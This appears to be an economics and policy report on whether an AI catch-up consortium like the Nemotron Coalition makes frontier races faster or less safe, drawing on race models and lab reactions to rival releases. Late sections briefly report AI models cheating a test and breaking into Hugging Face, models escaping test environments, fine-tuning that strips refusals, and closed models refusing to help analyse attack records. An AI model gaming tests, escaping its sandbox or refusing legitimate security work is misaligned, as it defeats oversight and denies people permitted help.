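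If nobody knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n firms has a 1/n chance of winning. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a firm's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the firm would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

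s = μ/(en).

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, five firms choose a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The risk falls to 50% if two of them merge and to 33% if three do. A firm with fewer rivals is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from its own carelessness.

This calculation assumes that merged firms are no more capable on average than any other firm, although a catch-up consortium is meant to make them more capable. It also doesn't apply once firms know each other's capabilities, because then only the gap between the top two matters. A merger between the third- and fourth-place firms doesn't change the leader's safety if they remain behind the second, but it narrows the gap if they move past it. Among firms with known capabilities, a pool without the leader can reduce safety or leave it the same, unless it overtakes the leader by a wide margin.

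AI companies are somewhere between these two cases. Everyone can see benchmark scores for released models, but companies may have stronger unreleased models.

### Luck and the danger from losers

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, question two assumptions behind these results. One is that the firm with the best score always wins, however small its lead. A slightly slower firm might still win by finding a better method or getting lucky. They find that races are usually safer when a small lead matters less.

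Suppose two equally capable firms compete, and a firm whose score is higher by x wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−mx)), so a larger m makes a given lead more likely to win. Each firm then chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5 and m = 5, a firm with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time, and both firms choose a safety level of 0.8. With m = 10, the same lead wins 88% of the time, and safety falls to 0.4. The 100% risk for level firms in the table therefore applies only when any lead is certain to win.

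A close race is still dangerous. Emery and colleagues find that firms with known capabilities become more careful as luck plays a larger role, except when their capabilities are close.

The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the risk increases when losers can cause one too, because firms that are behind cut more corners and each firm relies on the others to be careful. A consortium removes some of this danger if it replaces five weak and hasty projects with one, but may add to it if it gives each of five members a strong base model to adapt and release.

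They also describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap between rivals makes a disaster more likely if they are bitter enemies, and less likely if they are not. This may be because a laggard that would hate to lose takes desperate risks when it is far behind. In a race between bitter enemies, helping the laggard catch up could therefore lead it to take fewer risks.

### Fewer firms or richer firms

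A consortium might give each member more resources, or it might reduce the number of firms in the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies both changes. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

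Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI, and extra resources can make it safer. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the authors work, explains that firms with few rivals can put more into both safety and capability. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

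Above that size, firms also keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion, and a 40% chance of earning the winner $100 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if other firms will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $60 billion. Joining with a one-in-five chance of winning adds an expected $8 billion (a fifth of 40% of $100 billion), which reduces the firm's expected loss to $52 billion. The firm therefore joins, assuming that one more racer doesn't make a disaster much more likely.

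In this model, a consortium is most likely to improve safety if its members give up their own projects and few firms remain in the industry. There are then fewer racers, and the joint project has the money to be careful. If the members use the shared resources to keep building rival AI models, as Mistral and Reflection AI do, the number of racers stays the same and each is richer. AGI then arrives sooner and, in a crowded market, is also more dangerous.

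It is unclear whether today's AI industry is above or below the critical size. Some AI company leaders warn about catastrophic risks while investing billions in development. UChicago Harris suggests the model can explain this, but people who think the risks are worth taking would behave the same way.

### What makes a firm accept a month's delay?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much safety a firm must gain before it accepts a delay. The model covers a period of rapid progress, from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A month's delay gives safety research more time, which usually reduces the danger.

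A firm is reluctant to wait for three reasons. It prefers to have its profits sooner, a preference measured by the monthly discount rate r. It wants to beat its rivals to a prize, such as commercial leadership. And although its haste adds to a danger that all N firms share, it considers only the part that falls on itself.

Arriving a month earlier is worth r plus κ(N − 1)π/N to a firm, where κ measures how much a head start improves its odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Because each firm's own project contributes only 1/N of the danger, the firm accepts a month's delay only if a month is worth at least N times as much in safety:

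Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three firms, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the firms, none could gain on the others by hurrying, and the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%.

| Firms | Hurdle per month of delay | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
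| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ to make three racing firms use half their compute for capability research, so these risks are not forecasts. The direction of the results is more reliable than the numbers. With a risk of 25% instead, the hurdle for three firms falls to 1.7%, which is still about seven times as high as under a common rule.

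In Gan's model, reducing three firms to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but this result may not apply to consortia. Each firm in the model has the same amount of compute and doesn't get more when a rival disappears. Two firms that pool their compute would have twice as much as the third, and Gan does not calculate what happens then.

The value of a head start affects the risk about as much as the number of firms does. If a head start is worth half as much (κ is halved), the risk with three firms falls from 75% to 49%. If it is worth twice as much, the risk rises to 81%.

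### What if some firms share everything?

Sharing findings can remove the reward for speed. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every firm publishes its capability findings immediately. No firm can get ahead, because its discoveries help everyone equally. Each firm's research also increases the danger of the whole shared project, so a self-interested firm takes all of that danger into account. The hurdle falls to r, the same as under a common rule. Real releases are less effective, because firms publish late and keep some research private.

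Gan does not model a consortium without the leader, so what follows is an inference from the same steps. Suppose m of the N firms share all their findings with each other, and all N are level at the start. If a member speeds up the joint work, its partners arrive earlier too, so it improves its odds only against the N − m outsiders. The joint work also carries m/N of the total danger instead of 1/N. A member's hurdle becomes

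[Nr + κ(N − m)π] / m.

This equals the hurdle for ordinary racing when m is 1, and r when m is N, as in the ideal form of open source. If two of three firms share, the members' hurdle falls from about 8.3% to 2.25%, while the outsider's stays at 8.3%. The members then have much less reason to hurry, but the leader has as much reason as before.

The consortium could still make the race faster. The formula concerns only how much members want to hurry, and Gan measures the input to shared research as the average of firms' contributions. If five firms' research adds up to more than any of them could do alone, the joint model may arrive sooner even though each member uses less of its compute for capabilities.

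It also doesn't help much if the members are unusually careful. In Gan's calculation for three firms, one firm slows to the pace of the common rule, and the other two respond by cutting their research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule binds all three firms.

An open release, like the one Nvidia plans for Nemotron 4, does not solve this problem, because the leader can keep its own findings private and still gain an advantage by hurrying. Consortium members give up any chance of getting ahead through the work they share.

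### When a closer rival makes it easier to slow down

Most of these models treat the race as a single decision, but companies can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh studied what happens when they do. Their work came after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026 and the heads of rival companies supported the idea.

In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's increases.

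Two level firms can both race, or they can both pace themselves to stay exactly at the threshold. What they do depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing leads to disaster:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing is worth the danger even when both firms race, so lasting restraint is impossible.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile even for a firm whose rival never does. The firms can pace, and racing forever no longer makes sense.
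- If it is in between, both firms are better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which makes the two limits 0.5 and 1. The hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both racing and pacing can last.

If one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up, even when both firms expect to pace afterwards. The leader decides whether to wait for it. Waiting costs the leader its advantage, and the benefit of safe, lasting restraint comes only once they are level. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold. With the example's discount rate of 3, waiting for the follower at the pace of safety progress is worth

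1/3 + exp(−6G)/15

times the leader's initial rate of profit, where G is the capability gap. Racing forever is worth 0.345. With a gap of 0.1, waiting is worth 0.370, so the leader slows down. With a gap of 0.5, it is worth only 0.337, and the leader does better by racing than by waiting at once. The two are equal at a gap of about 0.29.

By this reasoning, a consortium that narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the leader more willing to slow down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader instead became less careful as its challenger got closer. The models differ mainly in what happens after the challenger catches up. In the Armstrong model, the race ends when the firm with the better score wins, so a close rival is only a threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that has caught up can also join the leader in holding back.

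The conclusion depends heavily on what the leader expects. With the same numbers, a leader that waits for a follower and then ends up in a race gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 from racing at once. A leader that expects the consortium to keep racing after it catches up therefore won't wait. Members of a consortium could try to change this expectation by committing to slow down once they catch up. The follower has no reason to slow down before then, because this would make the leader wait longer.

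Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases a model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same, pacing can last only if the delay is below about 0.61 units of time, which is long enough for a cheating firm to gain a lead of about 0.3. Members of a consortium may see more of each other's work, but this doesn't help them see what the leader is doing or help the leader see their private work.

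A consortium that also speeds up safety research could make a bigger difference. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the two limits fall to 0.4 and 0.8. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then above both, and racing forever is no longer self-sustaining. But the safety research doesn't have to come from a consortium, and it helps only if joint work that also raises the maximum speed of development doesn't outweigh it.

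The model also has only two firms. Three leaders with similar scores would already have to trust each other to slow down, and a consortium that caught up would be a fourth party they would have to watch.

### Shared base models and early release

Pooling can also make members race each other in a new way. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a product that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately or spend a period testing it first. An early release wins customers, but an unsafe product costs the firm money in liability. The two products are more likely to have the same flaws if the firms use similar technology, as they would if they shared a base model.

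Suppose that each product has a 56% chance of being unsafe and that tests find every flaw. A safe product earns a firm 1 unit per period if it is the only seller, and an unsafe product costs the firm 1 unit. A firm that releases alone without testing then expects to lose 0.12 units in the first period (0.56 minus 0.44). If both firms release at once, they split the market and each expects to lose 0.06 units, so they would do best together by waiting.

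A firm that goes first keeps 80% of the market later instead of 50%. But this head start helps only if both products are safe, because a firm with an unsafe rival gets the whole market anyway. If the risks are unrelated, both products are safe 19% of the time (0.44 × 0.44), so the head start is worth 0.058 (19% of 0.3). This is less than even the smaller loss of 0.06, so both firms wait.

If the products have exactly the same flaws, both are safe 44% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.132. This is more than the larger loss of 0.12, so each firm releases without testing, whatever the other does. The firms rush only because their products are now more likely to be safe at the same time, and so to compete, while each product's safety and the size of the market are unchanged.

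If the products are only partly alike, the head start may be worth between 0.06 and 0.12. Each firm then releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

This is a real concern for a consortium whose members adapt the same model and sell it to the same customers, but less so for the Nemotron Coalition, many of whose members are not close rivals. Members could also avoid the problem by agreeing not to release anything based on the joint model until it has passed certain tests, since they are all better off if they all wait.

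Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose both products have the same flaws and are 59% likely to be unsafe, tests find only 80% of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps just 60% of the market. The two firms would earn more in total if at least one released early, because the other could learn from what happened, but neither wants to take that risk. A shared base model can therefore lead to fewer early releases than would maximize the firms' combined profit. The public may be better off with fewer, because firms don't pay for all the harm an unsafe product causes.

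### How the predictions compare

How close the consortium gets to the leader matters in several of these models, but it doesn't alone determine whether the race becomes faster and less safe. A close challenger is most dangerous when the first firm to finish gets nearly all the rewards and the race then ends. It is least dangerous when the firms expect to go on competing for years, can see each other's progress and fear a disaster enough to slow down together.

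Today's AI companies meet some of these conditions on each side. The lead can change hands within weeks, which looks more like a continuing contest than a race with one finish. But the companies also hide much of their work, and the first to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody could overcome. A consortium could therefore do little harm for years, then become much more dangerous as companies got closer to automating AI research.

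The economists did not build these models with catch-up consortia in mind, so the predictions in the table are mostly inferences.

| Assumption | Predicted effect of a consortium | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms see each other's progress, and distant followers give up (the early patent-race models) | Followers return and both sides work harder | The joint project replaces several active racers |
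| Firms know each other's capabilities, and any lead wins (Armstrong and colleagues) | The leader spends less on safety as the gap narrows | The consortium overtakes by a wide margin, or the leader agrees to share its winnings |
| Nobody knows who is ahead (Armstrong and colleagues) | More safety, if members merge their projects | Members keep their own projects, or become so strong that they provoke the others |
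| Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | More safety, if it leaves few firms | Many firms remain and each has more resources |
| Firms compete for a prize and share the danger (Gan) | Members have less reason to hurry, but the leader has as much as before | Combined research speeds up the joint model by more than the members slow down |
| Level firms can slow down together (Fudenberg and Koh) | The leader becomes readier to wait | The hazard is low, progress is secret, or the leader expects the consortium to keep racing |
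| Firms with similar products gain by releasing first (Choi and colleagues) | Members release products based on the joint model too early | Members agree on tests before release, or poor tests make each wait for another to go first |

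## How have leading labs reacted when rivals caught up?

Economists' models differ on whether a leader speeds up or slows down when a challenger gets close. No AI consortium has caught up with a leader yet, so the closest evidence comes from single companies that have. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, caught up in January 2025, Google in November 2025 and Moonshot AI in July 2026.

### DeepSeek R1

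On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much per token for o1-preview as DeepSeek did for R1. DeepSeek reported that training R1's base model had cost only $5.6 million, though some analysts doubted its figures.

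OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases" (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). On January 31, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Wired reported that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of DeepSeek's R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025).

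R1 probably moved o3-mini's release by a few days at most. On January 17, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked outside researchers for testing o3-mini's safety, announced that OpenAI had a final version and promised it in about two weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* OpenAI released it on January 31, exactly two weeks later. OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, a newsletter article. Altman may have been thinking of other products, such as deep research, a research agent that OpenAI launched days after o3-mini.

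The same dates suggest that R1 did not cut o3-mini's safety tests short, since Altman had already thanked the outside testers. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had assessed o3-mini's risks in the same way as o1's, including by having outsiders try to make the model misbehave.

R1 had a clearer effect on prices and access. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days. With o3-mini, OpenAI also let free users try a reasoning model for the first time and tripled some subscribers' daily limit to 150 messages. But prices were already falling fast, so some of the cuts would have come without DeepSeek. OpenAI had cut its price per token by 95% since launching GPT-4 in March 2023, equivalent to a steady cut of about an eighth every month.

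Altman also said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI later released GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models. This move toward openness may be R1's most lasting effect on a leading lab, and it concerned what OpenAI gave away rather than how fast it developed models.

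Investors expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Altman instead wrote that computing power now mattered more than ever. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Nobody knows how much of that growth DeepSeek caused, but R1 did not lead the industry to spend less.

### Google's comeback and the "code red"

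Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on many tests. On December 1, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He wrote that the company would concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. The memo also delayed work on autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

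Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a further report in the Wall Street Journal that Altman had told teams to pause work towards AGI and on the video app Sora. If so, the challenge from Google sped up OpenAI's next product but slowed, at least briefly, the long-term research that worries safety researchers most. Most models of AI races treat capability as a single quantity, so they would not distinguish these two effects.

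OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to a Verge report cited by Sun (2025), OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it up to December 9. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined the date. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that she told reporters the model had been in development for many months, and that other executives said selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI released a nearly finished model early. If the original date was in December, the release came at most 20 days early.

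Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident it has followed its safety protocols. According to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2*, some employees objected to relying more on user feedback, because too much training on it had made earlier versions of ChatGPT excessively agreeable. A company in a hurry could make a product less safe in this way even if it ran every planned test.

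The code red was less exceptional than its name suggests. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had also declared one over DeepSeek and would probably do so once or twice a year. He said elsewhere that code reds usually last six to eight weeks. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that he also found Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared.

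An earlier code red, at Google, is a closer example of a trailing firm surprising a leader. In 2022 Google led AI research, and OpenAI was far smaller. Google declared the code red after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot within a few months anyway, but that its version still had many problems at the time. Google's first Gemini products produced historically inaccurate images, and its search summaries told people to eat glue. These mistakes are consistent with rushing, but careful companies also release faulty products.

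### Did competition shorten safety tests?

The most direct evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety testing comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's work told the newspaper that testers recently had only days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, according to The Decoder's article on the same report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

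The quality of the tests was also in question. OpenAI had promised to test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon after further training on relevant material, which a determined attacker might do. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI also tested unfinished versions of some models rather than the ones it released, which a former employee called bad practice.

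OpenAI replied that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the change, and GPT-4 perhaps involved more unknowns than later models. But better tools alone seem unlikely to have cut testing from six months to a few days.

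The sources said that OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are second-tier firms today, so this is some evidence that a leader may test less because of competition from firms below the top tier. DeepSeek was not among the rivals named, though it had released R1 only three months earlier. This suggests that OpenAI was responding to steady pressure from several well-funded rivals rather than to one surprising release.

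### Kimi K3 hurt other trailing firms most

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than most second-tier models do. At its release in July 2026, it ranked third on the then-current Intelligence Index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Running the full set of tests cost only 29% less with Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not cheap in the way R1 had been.

Taboga compared how investors reacted to the two Chinese models. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no listed shares, he used futures contracts on their expected value.

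| Company | Change after DeepSeek R1 | Change after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.AI) | No data | −35.1% |

Company earnings reports and, in 2026, the war between the United States and Iran also moved prices in these periods. The futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and may not be very informative. Still, the losses of Zhipu AI and MiniMax are so much larger than the others that they probably reflect Kimi K3. Both companies sell models similar to Moonshot's and have few other advantages, while OpenAI and Anthropic also have popular applications, long-standing business customers and the capacity to serve them.

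A consortium's successful joint model might hurt trailing firms outside the group more than it hurts the leaders, which would give the outside firms a strong reason to join or to form their own group. The leaders might not feel threatened enough to change their pace.

Usage figures also suggest that the leading labs are growing fast enough to tolerate a lot of competition from second-tier rivals. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the share of text handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, but the amount they handled grew almost fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, so its figures probably overstate the leaders' loss of share.

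Moonshot also had to stop taking new subscribers for a while because it could not serve them all. A consortium backed by Nvidia would be less likely to run out of chips, so it might take more customers from the leaders than Moonshot could with an equally good model.

### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

The leading labs publish frameworks that set out how they will test for and guard against catastrophic risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The change drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

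OpenAI attached four conditions to this adjustment. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. In 2026, OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of how it manages severe risks.

A consortium could meet the description even if it tested its model carefully. OpenAI can block dangerous requests on its own servers and ban the people who make them. Once a consortium publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without those controls and train it to ignore its safety training. An open release of a high-risk model might therefore count as a release without comparable safeguards. Nvidia's employees hope Nemotron 4 will be the best open model, but its release would trigger the clause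 only if the model was also capable enough to be high-risk.

The third condition offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose that releasing a model with weak safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1% to 3%. OpenAI would clearly have to keep its safeguards strong. Now suppose that a consortium has already published an equally capable model, raising the chance to 3%, and that a weakly protected OpenAI model would raise it to 3.2%. OpenAI would then add only a tenth as much risk as before, so it could more easily argue that relaxing its rules makes little difference. If every lab reasons this way, the small increases add up.

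From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. Its main argument was the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues had described in 2019. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued, as quoted in Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026).

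Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people thought. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Still, the change is the clearest case of a leading lab weakening a written safety commitment and citing competition as the reason. Anthropic did not blame any particular challenger. A new consortium would have strengthened its argument, as does any other frontier developer that continues its work.

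Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, so a consortium's release can no longer lead it to break that promise, but could still affect its decisions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their harms "from the perspective of the world at large". If a consortium has already made a dangerous ability freely available, Anthropic adds less harm by offering it too, as in the example above.

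Google DeepMind used broader wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A consortium without a comparable policy could weaken that commitment before releasing anything, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a release. Under all three approaches, a consortium could also do good by adopting safeguards as strong as the leaders', which would remove one excuse the leaders have for relaxing theirs.

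### How the leaders defend their position

The leaders also try to prevent rivals from copying their models through distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, mostly about coding, using software tools and multi-step tasks. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3, which did especially well on these kinds of tasks.

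Leading labs slow down accounts that seem to be extracting data automatically, and disrupt the networks that hide where requests come from. They also conceal or summarise their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material for a copier. If leading labs share what they know about fraudulent accounts, a copier banned by one will find it harder to start again with another.

Copying has a limit even without these defences. A model that imitates a better one learns what to do in situations the better model gets into, but not how to recover from mistakes the better model never makes. If it goes wrong with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is

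1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 100-step task. Reinforcement learning helps because the model practises in situations that its own errors have led to.

Both the defences and this limit make pooling more attractive to trailing firms. If they cannot copy a leader's coding skills, they need practice environments like those Prime Intellect brought to the Nemotron Coalition. The leaders' defences may encourage future consortia, but there is no good evidence that they caused this one. The coalition began three weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in the month after the accusation, but none of the three accused companies joined it, and Nvidia gave other reasons for pooling.

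Limits on access to the best models may matter more, because they affect ordinary customers too. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A month later, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that the leading closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack, so it had to use open ones. These events strengthen Lambert's case that businesses will pay to secure a supply of open models.

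The leaders can reduce this demand by giving away models of their own. OpenAI has released GPT-OSS, and Google has released Gemma, a family of small open models. Both companies signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, while Anthropic did not. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers cannot recall or update weights once they are public.

### Do the leaders mainly race each other?

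Leading labs release models so often that a launch soon after a rival's may be a coincidence. Suppose that three labs each release a model every six weeks, independently of each other and of the rival. Each lab then has a one in three chance of releasing a model in the two weeks after the rival's launch, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The rapid releases by American companies after Kimi K3, which Taboga describes, are therefore weak evidence of a reaction.

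Reports from inside the companies are more informative, and they mostly support the view that leaders worry most about each other. In December 2025 OpenAI moved staff and computing power in response to Google, which has billions of users and more money than any start-up. DeepSeek also caused a code red, but according to The AI Corner, Altman did not consider its model a big research update. The three leaders are now so close together that each has reason to hurry even without competition from other firms.

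Experimental evidence also suggests that rivals at the same level push each other hardest. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues had volunteers play pairs of competing firms, each of which could pay for research that might move it up one technological step. When the experimenters increased competition by reducing what level firms earned, those firms invested more, while firms that had fallen behind invested less, especially when the game was short. The volunteers risked little and endangered nobody, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard firms work than of how careful they are.

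But second-tier firms still matter. DeepSeek made OpenAI reconsider its policy on openness and probably its prices, and the people who described OpenAI's shorter tests named Meta and xAI among the rivals it was trying to match. OpenAI's response also seems to depend on the kind of challenge. When a cheap open model threatened what it could charge, OpenAI responded mostly by lowering prices, expanding free access and later releasing an open model of its own. It moved faster when Google threatened ChatGPT's position as the best product.

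The Nemotron Coalition is more like DeepSeek than Google. It plans to publish an open model that is fast and cheap to run, and Nvidia does not sell a rival to ChatGPT. If the leaders react as they did in 2025, they are more likely to lower prices than reduce testing. That would change if a consortium's model became good enough to win the leaders' most valuable customers, or capable enough for OpenAI to invoke its clause about high-risk systems.

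## Do consortia spread safety norms among their members?

When firms with different safety standards form a consortium, the careful members might bring the others up to their level, or the group might settle for whatever its least careful member accepts. Whether the consortium adopts safeguards as strong as those of the leading AI firms depends on which of these happens.

### Five channels, and how each can fail

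Consortia can spread safety norms most directly through a shared base model. If its developers train it to refuse requests for help building weapons, every product built on it starts with that training, including products from companies with no safety staff. But members then adapt the model, which can accidentally undo the safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found that further training weakened models' refusals even when the training examples were harmless.

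A common base also gives every member the same flaws. Suppose any model has a one in ten chance of a serious hidden flaw. If five companies use five unrelated models, there is a 59% chance that none of the models has a flaw and a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. Sharing one base raises the chance that no company has a flawed model to 90%, but it also raises the chance that all five do to 10%.

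Shared tests let small companies check for dangers they could not afford to study alone, and make results comparable. But members may train their models to pass those tests and neglect whatever the tests leave out. A weak test can do more harm than no test, because customers take a pass as proof of safety.

Companies that share incident reports can warn each other about near misses. Firms can also copy each other's openness without a joint project. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. In a consortium, though, reporting an incident means admitting a failure to competitors, and members who report only to each other might agree to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

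A consortium could also require firms to meet entry conditions, such as publishing a safety policy, before it shares compute or data with them. But it is likely to waive these conditions for the firms whose contributions it most wants.

Safety staff who meet regularly can pass on methods that nobody writes down. A tester who knows that another company tests for two months has a better argument for more time when managers offer two weeks. Such meetings can also keep standards low, as when German car makers used technical talks to agree not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

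### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, is the largest group dealing with safety that is made up mostly of second-tier AI firms and their customers. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM, SpaceXAI, Mistral, Reflection AI and several other members of the Nemotron Coalition. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list.

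The partners share tools for defending software and AI agents. Microsoft contributes a system of agents that look for bugs and prove an attacker could exploit them. The computer maker HPE contributes to a method for checking an agent's identity before it gets access to company systems. Hugging Face offers a file format for model weights that cannot carry hidden code, and Nvidia offers software that makes an agent's actions easier to trace and audit.

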